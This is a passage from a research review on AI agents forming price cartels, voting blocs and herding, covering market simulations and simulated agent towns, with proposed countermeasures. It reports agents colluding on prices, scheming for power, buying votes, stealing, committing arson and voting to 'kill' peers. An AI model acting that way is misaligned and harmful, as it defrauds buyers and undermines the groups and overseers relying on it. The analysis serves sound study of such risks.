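Herding can enlarge the pricing error caused by one wealthy agent. Suppose, as a simplification, that the price is the average of all agents' valuations, weighted by money, and that one agent with 20 percent of the money overvalues an outcome by 0.30. If all the others value the outcome correctly, the price is 0.06 too high. If they instead give equal weight to the true value and the market price, the error grows to 0.10, because they partly rely on an inflated price. If they give the market price 90 percent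 of the weight, the error grows to 0.21.

In a betting market, unlike an ordinary vote, anyone who knows better can profit by betting against the whale. This defence depends on the other traders having independent information, which the simulation assumes. A typical signal in the simulation has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average of 100 independent signals is off by only about 0.03. If the signals had a correlation of 0.70, as between Begin and colleagues' copies, the average would be off by about 0.27. Few traders would then be able to recognise the whale's mistake, and many might share it.

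### Votes weighted by tokens

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) manage shared funds and software through votes recorded on a blockchain. Members usually have one vote per token they own, so a member with many tokens can have as much power as a bloc of smaller holders. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, reported in 2022 that in several major DAOs less than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power.

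The effective-number formula extends to unequal votes. If *w* is each voter's share of the tokens and *S* is the sum of the squared shares,

effective number = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*S*)

With equal shares, *S* is 1/*N* and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Suppose one member owns 40 percent of the tokens and 60 others own 1 percent each. Then *S* is 0.166, and the 61 members count as about 6 even if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.40, they count as about 2. The large holder needs only 11 of the other 60 to agree. If those 60 vote at random, the chance that the large holder fails to win is less than one in a million.

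AI voters could concentrate decisions further. *DAO-AI* (2025) built an agent that reads a proposal, retrieves earlier discussions and decides how to vote. Its votes on more than 3,000 real proposals agreed strongly with both the human voters and the token-weighted outcomes.

High agreement between an agent's votes and past outcomes is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 95 percent of proposals pass, a program that always votes yes agrees with 95 percent of outcomes. An agent that reads past discussions may also pick up the views of the people whose votes it is then compared with. Agreement with past outcomes also does not show what would happen if many members used the same agent. Their votes would nearly always match, so the organisation could have thousands of nominal voters but only a few independent judgements.

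### Alliances and bargaining

Language-model agents can form blocs by bargaining as well as through shared errors. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents read a legal dilemma, proposed rules, defended them and voted on each other's proposals. The study used ten open-source models, both in groups where every agent used the same model and in mixed groups. It tracked who voted for whom and reported that agents formed alliances, betrayed trust and adapted their arguments to win votes without being told to.

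Voting patterns alone can suggest alliances that don't exist. If five agents each vote at random for one of the other four, any two of them will vote for each other in 1 round out of 16 on average. With ten possible pairs, that makes about 0.6 mutual votes per round by chance. Two agents may also support each other repeatedly because they run on the same model and like the same kind of rule. It is stronger evidence of a real alliance if an agent changes its vote after another agent breaks a promise to it.

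*Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) gave agents more reason to scheme by assigning them detailed personas with traumatic memories and hidden agendas. The agents debated, legislated and held elections during crises such as budget shortfalls. The study measured how often they put their own power ahead of public welfare, and found that this depended on the institutions they worked under. Because the researchers wrote the hidden agendas, the experiment is better evidence of how institutions restrain schemers than of whether agents would scheme on their own.

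### Five small societies

In *Emergence World*, the longest-running of these experiments, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could talk, publish articles, steal, set fire to buildings and trade credits, which they needed to stay alive. They could also propose laws, new tools or the removal of another agent. A proposal took effect when 70 percent of all agents supported it, so any four agents could block it by withholding their votes.

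The researchers work for Emergence AI, a start-up that develops AI agents, and they ran five versions of the town. Four versions each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The researchers ran each version several times and say the broad outcome was consistent, but the published figures come from one run per version. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, makes no causal claims about the models.

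| Town | Survivors | Votes in favour | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 55–85% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 55–85% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes cast | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Close to 55% | 15 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of those votes were in favour. That doesn't mean 98 percent of the proposals passed. Each proposal needed six votes in addition to the proposer's automatic support, so about 325 votes in favour could have passed at most 54 proposals.

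Emergence AI calls this a rubber-stamp dynamic. The agents voted almost unanimously even though their instructions urged them to weigh each proposal critically and not to support everything. But this doesn't establish that they formed a bloc, because six independent agents that each vote yes 98 percent of the time would be unanimous on 89 percent of proposals. Evidence of a bloc would be that the rare votes against fell on the same few proposals more often than chance would predict. Some opponents may also never have voted, because proposals passed as soon as they had enough support.

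The mixed town had two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Its agents voted often but disagreed with one another much more. The 70 percent threshold magnifies the effect of such disagreement on how many proposals pass. If the nine agents other than the proposer each voted yes 55 percent of the time, independently, only about 36 percent of proposals would pass. At 98 percent, nearly all would.

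This fits the finding that different models make less correlated errors, but one run can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effects of everything else that happened in the town. Seven of the ten agents died, and two of the Gemini agents committed most of the crimes. Akkil and colleagues also did not report votes by model, so it isn't clear whether the two Claude agents still approved almost everything alongside agents on other models.

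In the Gemini town, voters rejected 27 percent of 26 proposals, according to Gizmodo. The Grok town lost all its agents within four days, after a wave of violence, theft and arson. It held too few votes to show whether a bloc formed. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted and died within a week because they neglected their own survival.

A sequel in September 2026 exposed agents to misinformation and other shocks. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the company ran seven identical worlds for 16 days. According to the company, agents gave in to social pressure. In one scenario, they accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

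This could be conformity, with agents following the majority against their own judgement, or a shared false signal, with each agent voting sensibly given what it had heard. Having agents vote before they see how others voted would help distinguish the two, but Barkley's account doesn't describe such a test and has no vote counts.

### Whether any voting bloc was enforced

None of these studies shows an enforced voting cartel, whose members would punish an agent for voting differently. Begin and colleagues' copies each bet on the answer they believed, so they had no reason to bet differently. *NomicLaw* comes closer because it found alliances and betrayals, but a betrayal is evidence of a cartel only if the other members punish it.

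The agents in Emergence World had more opportunity to buy or force votes. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes. Akkil and colleagues checked the offers in all five towns against voting and payment records and could confirm only two trades. In the Grok town, two agents voted for each other's proposals as promised, without any payment. In the mixed town, an agent sent credits for a vote, but the recipient returned them and announced that its support was not for sale.

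Some of this bargaining came from the prompts, which instructed the agent in charge of resources to lobby others in person before votes and to use its resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. But almost none of the offers led to a completed deal, so counting offers would greatly overstate how many votes could be won this way.

Akkil and colleagues list threats such as "vote for my proposal, or else" among the violations they want to track, but have not yet measured them systematically. Agents could punish each other. Kade, a Claude agent in the mixed town, threatened another agent and stole its credits twice, though in retaliation for burning down Kade's home rather than for a vote.

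Researchers could adapt Tran and Yu's test for sellers by copying the town just before a vote and reversing one bloc member's vote in the copy. The bloc would be enforced if the other members then withheld votes or credits from that member, or moved to expel it, and it lost more than it had gained by switching its vote. A weaker test would use the published logs of Emergence World to check whether agents that voted no received less support afterwards. A drop in support alone wouldn't prove punishment, because an agent that often disagrees with the majority may also make proposals that the majority dislikes.

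## Which design choices make price cartels more or less likely?

A design choice can make a price cartel more or less likely by changing the gain from undercutting, the loss from retaliation or the chance of detection. Firms make some of these choices when they set up their agents, and platforms and regulators make others. Most experiments on these choices measured only prices, so they can show that a choice lowers prices but not that it breaks up a cartel.

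### The number of sellers

Suppose *N* sellers offer identical goods and split the monopoly profit Π equally, so each earns Π/*N* a period. A seller that charges slightly less than the others takes every customer and earns almost all of Π once. If the others respond by pricing at cost forever, it earns nothing afterwards. The cartel therefore holds if

(Π/*N*) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*, so the discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two sellers and 0.8 with five. Each additional seller shrinks a member's share of the cartel's profit, but the reward for undercutting stays the same. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, puts the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion.

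Keppo and colleagues tested this with copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the market of Calvano and colleagues. The prompts gave every seller a discount factor of 0.95. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run, and considered prices settled once all sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive periods.

The study compares prices in every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, although under the same demand formula the competitive price falls to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The table adds a comparison with these lower prices.

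| Sellers | Threshold, identical goods | Price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number | Price index | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 | Never |

Three sellers charged higher prices than two sellers did, which the theory does not predict. Their prices were higher partly because the monopoly price in this market also rises, from 1.93 with two sellers to 2.00 with three, since each new product is slightly different and gives customers another reason to buy. The three sellers settled on exactly 2.00, which may have been easier to converge on without communicating because it is a round number.

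Prices fell with four and five sellers. But the gap between the actual price and the competitive price for that number of sellers was as large with four sellers as with two, so a fourth seller did not make the market competitive. The figure for five sellers is an underestimate because, when prices didn't settle, the study reported only the lowest final price in each run.

The discount factor of 0.95 is well above the threshold of 0.8, so the threshold cannot explain why prices failed to settle with five sellers. Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure to uncertainty about what rivals will do, and sellers in larger markets did write more about being undercut. The test for settled prices also gets harder to pass as the market grows, because the number of pairs of prices that must stay close together rises from one with two sellers to ten with five.

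### Impatient and poorly informed sellers

Keppo and colleagues also changed one seller at a time in two-seller markets. They repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, running each test five times. The percentages are relative to the competitive price.

| The two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see past prices | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
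| One considers only current profit | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| Both consider only current profit | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |

In theory, one impatient seller is enough to break a cartel, because the threat of a future price war doesn't deter that seller. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience disrupt coordination, but their DeepSeek results don't quite support this. The price was 1.80 with two patient sellers, 1.62 with one patient and one impatient seller, and 1.47 with two impatient sellers. Each impatient seller seems to lower the price by about the same amount, and buyers did best when both sellers were equally impatient.

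Poor information weakens a cartel in a different way, because a seller can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice. Suppose that in the two-price market described earlier, a rival notices undercutting with probability ρ. The grim-trigger condition then becomes

δ ≥ 5 / (5 + 4ρ)

The threshold is 0.56 if the rival always notices, 0.71 if it notices half the time, and 0.83 if it notices a quarter of the time.

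In the experiment, the poorly informed seller saw only its own prices, sales and profits. In the run the study describes in detail, it stayed at 1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to lead prices up. The rival then settled at 1.55 to take some of its customers. The poorly informed seller could have inferred the rival's price changes from its own sales, since demand in this market has no random component. Hiding prices may therefore have less effect on a model that reasons better about its sales.

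Keppo and colleagues see the result as support for the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The settlement targeted pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data. The experiment is only loosely comparable, because it hid past prices from one seller and left the other fully informed. A restriction on data sharing would normally apply to every firm, and the study did not test a market where neither seller could see past prices.

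The GPT-5-mini results also show that a lower price can make a cartel more profitable. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.93. At that price each would earn about 0.24 a period, barely more than the competitive profit of 0.22. At 2.00, the average price when one seller was impatient, each would earn about 0.33, close to the monopoly profit of 0.34. The impatient seller lowered prices for buyers but also brought them closer to the monopoly price.

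### Rivals that run on different software

Competing firms may buy their pricing software from different vendors. Keppo and colleagues paired a DeepSeek seller with a Q-learning seller that had trained against another Q-learner. Prices never settled within 1,000 periods. The lowest final price was on average 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8 percent above it when the Q-learner kept learning.

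Their explanation is that the language model kept prices stable as a signal of cooperation, which the Q-learner could not interpret. Another explanation is that the two sellers had no earlier experience with each other, since Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also lost most of their coordination when they met new partners with the same algorithm. A Q-learner can adapt to a new partner, but 1,000 periods is a short time for that. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that different algorithms would keep prices low permanently.

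Differences in model size did not help buyers. When a 32-billion-parameter seller faced one with 14 billion parameters, the average price was 1.78, 21 percent above the competitive level and almost the same as for two large models. Both sellers were patient and could see each other's prices, so the size difference gave neither a new reason to undercut and only slowed them down, from 195 periods to 458. In the run described in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually learned to keep its price close to its rival's.

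Lee mixed commercial models from four companies in a market with four sellers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and a small DeepSeek model. Each was its company's cheapest model, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The table compares the profit index in five mixed markets with the average for single-model markets of the same models.

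| Sellers | Mixed market | Single-model average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The pattern depends on each model's opening price and on when it stops changing its price. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers. Prices fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude sellers rarely changed theirs. In markets with two Gemini sellers, prices started higher and tended to settle higher. Claude sellers started lower, and DeepSeek sellers drove Claude's prices down further by undercutting them early on.

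Including a GPT-5-nano seller usually kept prices from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Buyers did not reliably benefit. Four GPT sellers charged 2.62 on average and earned less than they would have under competition, because so many customers bought nothing.

Taken together, mixed markets did not differ significantly from single-model markets (0.31 against 0.40). The evidence for any single combination is also weak. None of the seven mixed markets differed significantly on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, though the market with one seller of each model did on a second test.

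Both studies suggest that using different models does not reliably prevent cartels, and that one seller that keeps changing its price can stop a whole market from settling. Their results differ on how hard it is for four sellers to coordinate. Keppo and colleagues' four DeepSeek sellers needed 542 periods to reach a price index of 0.42, while Lee's four Claude sellers settled within 15 periods and reached 0.80 in the same market. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the addition of a fourth competitor.

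The two studies also differ on who profits. In Lee's markets, the model that kept prices high earned less than its partner. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that raised prices would find the one that gained least. In Keppo and colleagues' detailed run, the larger model, which is supposed to be the leader, ended up charging slightly less than its follower, about 1.75 against 1.80. At those prices it would earn more, about 0.34 a period against 0.30.

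Lee's leaders also did little to defend the high price. After period 30, Gemini sellers responded to only 22 percent of new undercuts by cutting their own price, and Claude sellers to only 18 percent. Lee did not test enforcement by forcing price cuts, but these figures suggest that many of the high prices lasted because sellers had stopped adjusting, not because they feared retaliation.

### What the instructions tell the agents

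The simplest instruction is not to collude. Keppo and colleagues gave it to two patient GPT-5-mini sellers, without explaining how to avoid collusion, and the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the sellers would have earned only about a tenth of the competitive profit, and a firm would have little reason to accept that instruction. The same model also charged 1.05 when its prompt merely told it to ignore future profit, so it may take any instruction on pricing to an extreme.

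Other models respond less to warnings. Garra warned DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers that a regulator was monitoring the market, and prices fell but usually stayed above the competitive level. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an external enforcement mechanism did. A warning may be worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but its effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

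Instructions can also make high prices more stable. Many developers now let a language model improve an agent's prompt automatically. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (April 2026), Tian tested how this affects a market. Two GPT-5.2 sellers shared one set of strategic advice, initially blank, and traded for 30 periods in each of four markets. Another language model then read the records and revised the advice, and the process repeated three times. The revisions could not include specific prices or secret signals.

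By the third revision, the advice was to set prices relative to the competitor's, avoid ties, and stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results. The sellers' prices became steadier, and their individual profits moved closer to the monopoly level. The pattern also appeared in four markets that the optimising model had not seen. Total profit did not change significantly, so the advice made collusion more balanced and predictable but not clearly more profitable.

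The evidence is weak. The improvement in individual profits had a p-value of 0.03, but Tian compared three revisions with the starting point, and a simple correction for this would raise it to 0.09. The optimising model was also meant to increase the sellers' combined profit, as a cartel would. Tian's set-up is like a software vendor tuning one prompt for competing clients. It doesn't show what would happen if each firm optimised its own prompt for its own profit.

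Removing an incentive to collude may not end the collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that agents can continue to collude after the reward is gone when they keep their memory of the earlier period.

### Penalties and new competitors

In September 2026, Garra compared the warning with two stronger interventions, using Fish and colleagues' profit and volume wordings. Each combination ran seven times. The price index in the last row uses the benchmarks for a market with a third seller.

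| Intervention | Price, profit wording | Price index | Runs above competitive price | Price, volume wording | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

For expected damages, a simulated regulator reduced the profit that each seller saw:

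reported profit = profit − probability of detection × accumulated overcharge

The probability of detection rose with the average price in the market, and a seller's accumulated overcharge grew as long as the seller charged more than the competitive price. The sellers did not know the formula and saw only that high prices earned them less than before. Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they suspected a regulator.

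Damages can also weaken a cartel that depends on retaliation. Suppose each seller in the two-price market expects to pay damages of 2 a period while both charge the high price, and a seller that undercuts pays nothing. Each seller then earns 8 a period in the cartel instead of 10, and the discount factor needed to sustain the cartel rises from 5/9 to 7/9. With damages of 4, a seller would earn no more in the cartel than by competing.

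Garra took the idea from the economist Joseph Harrington, who showed that a fixed fine doesn't affect the price a cartel eventually settles on, whereas damages lower it. A fixed fine is the same whether the overcharge is large or small, so a cartel that accepts the risk of being fined has no reason to charge less.

A real regulator would find it harder to calculate damages than Garra's regulator, which knew the competitive price exactly. A real one would have to estimate that price from uncertain costs, a problem Hartline and colleagues also faced in their audit.

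Adding a third seller lowered prices most. This seller drew a random price around 1.47 each period and took customers from the other two. Some of this effect is ordinary competition, since an extra product lowers the competitive price to about 1.38. The two language-model sellers charged less than 1.38 with both wordings. Garra suggests these low prices may reflect excessive competitive pressure. The intervention would also be expensive, because somebody would have to run a real business that doesn't set prices to maximise profit.

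These results are preliminary. They come from one model, and the significance tests compare the two wordings under each intervention instead of comparing each intervention with no intervention. With only seven runs, finding no significant difference between the wordings under an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention removed the difference.

### The rules of the marketplace

A platform such as an online marketplace can influence prices without access to the sellers' software. It can choose not to give sellers a chat channel, which removes the easiest way to propose a cartel, and it can decide which products customers see first.

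*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers extra exposure when they cut their prices. If that exposure raised the profit from undercutting in the two-price market from 15 to 20 and changed nothing else, the discount factor needed to sustain a cartel would rise from 0.56 to about 0.71.

Very patient sellers could still collude under this rule. They could also take turns being slightly cheaper, so that each gets the extra exposure half the time while prices stay high. A stronger rule could keep promoting the seller that cut its price first, even after its rivals match the cut. If that seller earned 10 a period during the price war instead of 6, it would lose nothing from retaliation, and the sellers could not sustain the cartel however patient they were.

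Johnson and colleagues found in theory that steering can strongly benefit buyers even when sellers are infinitely patient and try to collude. In their simulations with Q-learning sellers, however, simple rules were sometimes not enough to produce low prices. The platform then needed rules that took past behaviour into account and treated sellers differently, which stopped the algorithms from taking turns and splitting the profit. In a working paper with the same title, Rhodes, Johnson and Wildenbeest (2020) also found that rules that help buyers can raise the platform's own profit, depending on how it earns its revenue. A platform whose profit would not rise has less reason to adopt them.

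A platform can also learn its rules by trial and error. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a program to control the buy box, the part of a shopping page that promotes a particular offer. The program chose a rule, simulated sellers learned to set prices under it, and the program adjusted the rule to benefit buyers. The resulting rules prevented collusion and still worked well when the sellers behaved differently or had costs outside the range used in training. The simulated sellers learned from profit alone, so it isn't clear how well the rules would work against language models that can read and reason about them.

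Some markets may need stronger measures against collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) studied competing platforms that each connect two groups, such as ride-hailing apps that connect drivers and passengers. Platforms that set prices with Q-learning colluded more when each group cared more about how many people in the other group used the platform. The study proposes adding a penalty to the learning formula, but a platform that profits from high prices would have little reason to add one voluntarily.

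*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that few studies propose ways to reduce AI collusion, and that existing studies cover a narrow range of economic settings. The table compares the design choices by their effect on prices and the strength of the evidence.

| Choice | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than three sellers | Lower prices, but still above the competitive level | Moderate for one model (Keppo and colleagues); four Claude sellers still settled quickly on high prices (Lee) |
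| An impatient seller | Lower prices | Moderate; two models, but one stayed above the monopoly price (Keppo and colleagues) |
| Hiding past prices from one seller | Lower prices | Moderate; same two models, and no test with both sellers uninformed (Keppo and colleagues) |
| A Q-learning rival | Prices near the competitive level | Weak; the sellers had not trained together (Keppo and colleagues) |
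| Models of different sizes | Almost none | Weak; one pairing, ten runs (Keppo and colleagues) |
| Models from different companies | Up or down, depending on the models | Moderate for the overall pattern, weak for each combination (Lee) |
| One prompt optimised for joint profit | Steadier collusion, similar total profit | Weak (Tian) |
| A warning or ban in the prompt | From no effect to prices near cost | Mixed across models (Garra; Keppo and colleagues) |
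| Damages that grow with the overcharge | Prices close to the competitive level | Preliminary; seven runs per wording (Garra) |
| A third seller with random prices | Prices below the competitive level | Preliminary; partly ordinary competition (Garra) |
| Steering customers to cheaper sellers | Lower prices, though simple rules may fail | Good in theory and simulation, untested on language models (Johnson and colleagues; Brero and colleagues) |
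| Letting agents keep their memory | Collusion can outlast its reward | Preliminary (*Sticky Collusion*) |

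## Which design choices make drift and bloc voting more or less likely?

Designers can influence drift and bloc voting by changing which opinions each agent sees, when it sees them, and how the group counts votes. A price cartel weakens when members can profit by undercutting it, but most of the blocs and drifting groups described so far have no agreement for members to break.

### Who hears whom

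*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) varied only the network. Its 100 agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Opinions ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and each agent started at 0 or 6. In each of 100 rounds, every agent debated a random neighbour, then moved one step toward the neighbour's opinion if it accepted the argument and one step away if it rejected it.

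The homophily setting, *h*, controlled which agents were linked. Agents had links only to the other group at *h* = 0, to either group without preference at 0.5, and only to their own group at 1. The groups were split 50/50, 70/30 or 90/10, and the side that agreed was always the minority in the uneven splits. The experiment used two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, with ten runs per setting.

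When the groups were equal in size and *h* was 0.25 or below, Llama agents gave up extreme opinions within about 20 rounds and mostly settled on mild or moderate agreement. The shift was slower at 0.5 and 0.75, and at 1 the population stayed fragmented. Gemma agents hardly changed their opinions in any network until the researchers told them how their neighbours' opinions were distributed. The table shows the results when only ten agents agreed at the start.

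| Links | Llama | Llama, told neighbours' opinions | Gemma | Gemma, told neighbours' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only between groups (*h* = 0) | Shifted to agreement | Shifted to agreement | Stayed near 90/10 | Agreement spread widely |
| Mixed (*h* = 0.25 to 0.75) | Mostly stayed on the disagreeing side | Shifted to agreement | Stayed near 90/10 | Stayed near 90/10 |
| Only within groups (*h* = 1) | Majority held | Majority held | Stayed near 90/10 | Stayed near 90/10 |

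At *h* = 0, ten agents could sway the other ninety because each of the ninety was linked only to the ten, and so initially heard from nobody on its own side. A small group's influence therefore depends on its share of what other agents hear, which can be far larger than its share of the population.

That doesn't explain why Llama agents also shifted in mixed networks, where many neighbours disagreed. Llama may lean toward agreeing, and the uneven splits can't rule this out because the minority never held the opposite view. The prompt was also confusing because it described the third option, which left an opinion unchanged, as ignoring "your original opinion". Cau and colleagues acknowledge that they used one topic and only one network for each level of homophily.

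Still, the results suggest that links between groups break up camps but increase drift, because they let a model's own leaning move the whole population in one direction.

### Similar or varied personalities

Designers often give agents different personas to keep a group from thinking alike. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether this works and whether a less divided group makes worse decisions. The study ran 991 simulations, nearly all with 100 agents on a simulated social network. Each agent's prompt set its levels of five personality traits, including openness and agreeableness. Over 30 rounds, the agents read a feed, posted, replied and followed each other. The researcher asked for their opinions privately, on a scale from −3 to +3, and had them estimate real quantities whose values were known.

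In one experiment, only the spread of personality traits changed, and the average stayed the same. The results below are for the main model, Llama 3.1 8B. The variance is the square of the dispersion.

| Spread of traits | Variance of opinions | Replies to an agent on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.49 | 4% |
| Medium (baseline) | 1.26 | 17% |
| Wide | 1.58 | 18% |

Agents with similar personalities held similar opinions, but they also stopped talking to those who disagreed. Highly agreeable agents also rarely replied to opponents. They sent more replies than the baseline group (598 against 435), but only 25 went to agents on the opposing side, compared with 72 in the baseline group, even though the number of opposing pairs had fallen by only about a sixth. An agreeable group is also a poor safeguard against drift. Its opinions ended further from neutral, and in one typical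 run 98 of the 100 agents finished on the same side.

Bin Tareaf found, contrary to expectation, that less polarised groups were no less accurate in their estimates. Groups with more replies across the divide were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. Groups with more varied opinions were also slightly more accurate (0.27).

Part of this is arithmetic. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

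Suppose the true value is 6 and two agents estimate 5.8 and 6.4. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The variance of their estimates is 0.09, and subtracting it from 0.10 gives 0.01, the squared error of their average estimate, 6.1. For the same average squared error, agents with more varied estimates produce a more accurate average, even if they never talk.

After adjusting for this and for the spread of traits, the correlation with varied opinions fell to 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, and the correlation with replies across the divide fell to 0.24. But among groups with the same mix of personalities, more contact across the divide did not reliably go with better accuracy, so contact itself may not be the cause. The agents also barely changed their private estimates after discussion. Designers still have an arithmetic reason to vary the agents, because the group's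 average does improve.

The results depend on the model. A wider spread of traits produced more varied opinions in Qwen2.5-14B, but not in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researcher raised or lowered one trait at a time, the effect went in the same direction across models about as often as chance would predict.

### Subtracting the drift that would have happened anyway

To tell whether somebody is manipulating a population of agents, an operator needs to know how the agents' opinions would have changed without interference. Nasim and Fay measured this in groups of 30 agents, each of which read posts from four others for 33 rounds. The groups discussed eight claims, ranging from the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism to the well-supported claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality.

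With no campaign at all, average opinion on a scale from −1 to +1 fell by 0.15 on the first claim and rose by 0.15 on the second. The researchers then added agents that campaigned for or against each claim, and calculated

effect of the campaign = average opinion with the campaign − average opinion without it

Both runs used the same network, personas and starting opinions. If opinion falls by 0.37 with a campaign and by 0.15 without one, the campaign accounts for 0.22 of the fall. On the MMR claim, about two fifths of the change under rival campaigns would have happened without them.

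Subtraction isn't enough if the campaigners don't argue the side they were assigned. The agent assigned to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97 percent of its messages. On child mortality, the agent assigned to argue against vaccination supported it 58 percent of the time. Anyone who relied on the assigned roles would have wrongly concluded that arguments against vaccination make agents favour it.

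The population also lost 29 to 45 percent of its variance without any campaign, and every campaign reduced the variance further. An operator who monitored only polarisation would therefore see a successful campaign as an improvement.

Bin Tareaf used another simple control, a neutral question about pizza toppings. In one model, groups that gave more extreme answers on politics also gave more varied answers about pizza. Some of their apparent move toward extremes therefore reflected a general tendency to answer more emphatically.

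### When persuasion arrives

Nasim and Fay also tested the timing of messages for and against the contested claim that economies can grow without raising carbon emissions. Each side could send 250 messages, to one agent at a time, and sent them early, late or evenly over 25 rounds. The supporter of the claim did best when the two sides spoke at different times. It gained 0.15 by speaking early against a late opponent, but only 0.06 when both spoke early and 0.03 when both spoke late.

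Neither side had a schedule it could safely commit to, because if the opponent moved its messages to match the supporter's, the supporter would want to move away again. In a matched population that followed a bounded-confidence rule, both sides did best by speaking last.

This suggests that a correction should arrive while the misleading campaign is running, but the evidence is limited. Most combinations had only eight runs, and the advantage of speaking at different times was barely distinguishable from zero across the full set of schedules. A smaller test on a second claim and a second network showed the same pattern.

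### Private judgements before discussion

In the information cascades described earlier, agents copy the first few decisions, so the information later agents had never reaches the group. The obvious remedy is to have every agent record its own answer before it sees the others'.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing earlier choices affected agents running on 13 models. Agents saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently. In 16 other populations of 720, agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in half of these populations the most popular songs also came first in the list.

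All 13 models herded. When song titles were in random order, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did in 12 of the 13 models. When popular songs came first, this was true of all 13. Models designed to reason before answering herded less. With random order, recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as they had in a well-known experiment with people. The comparison is rough because the people listened to recordings and chose which to download.

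The study is strong evidence that visible counts create blocs, but it doesn't show that they reduce accuracy, because songs have no correct answer. It compared agents that saw the counts with agents that never did, and did not test agents that answered privately and then discussed.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) comes closer to that procedure. Each agent answers once before discussion, then in later rounds gives a private answer that the other agents don't see and a public answer for the group. If the two differ, the agent may be publicly following the majority against its own judgement. According to the title, the group gains less from discussion when agents hold back their disagreement.

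Studies of people have produced mixed results on how harmful early influence is. According to Bin Tareaf's review, one experiment found that it made people's estimates more alike but no more accurate, while another found that it can improve group estimates when no member is central to the network.

### Separate evidence, and a record of where it came from

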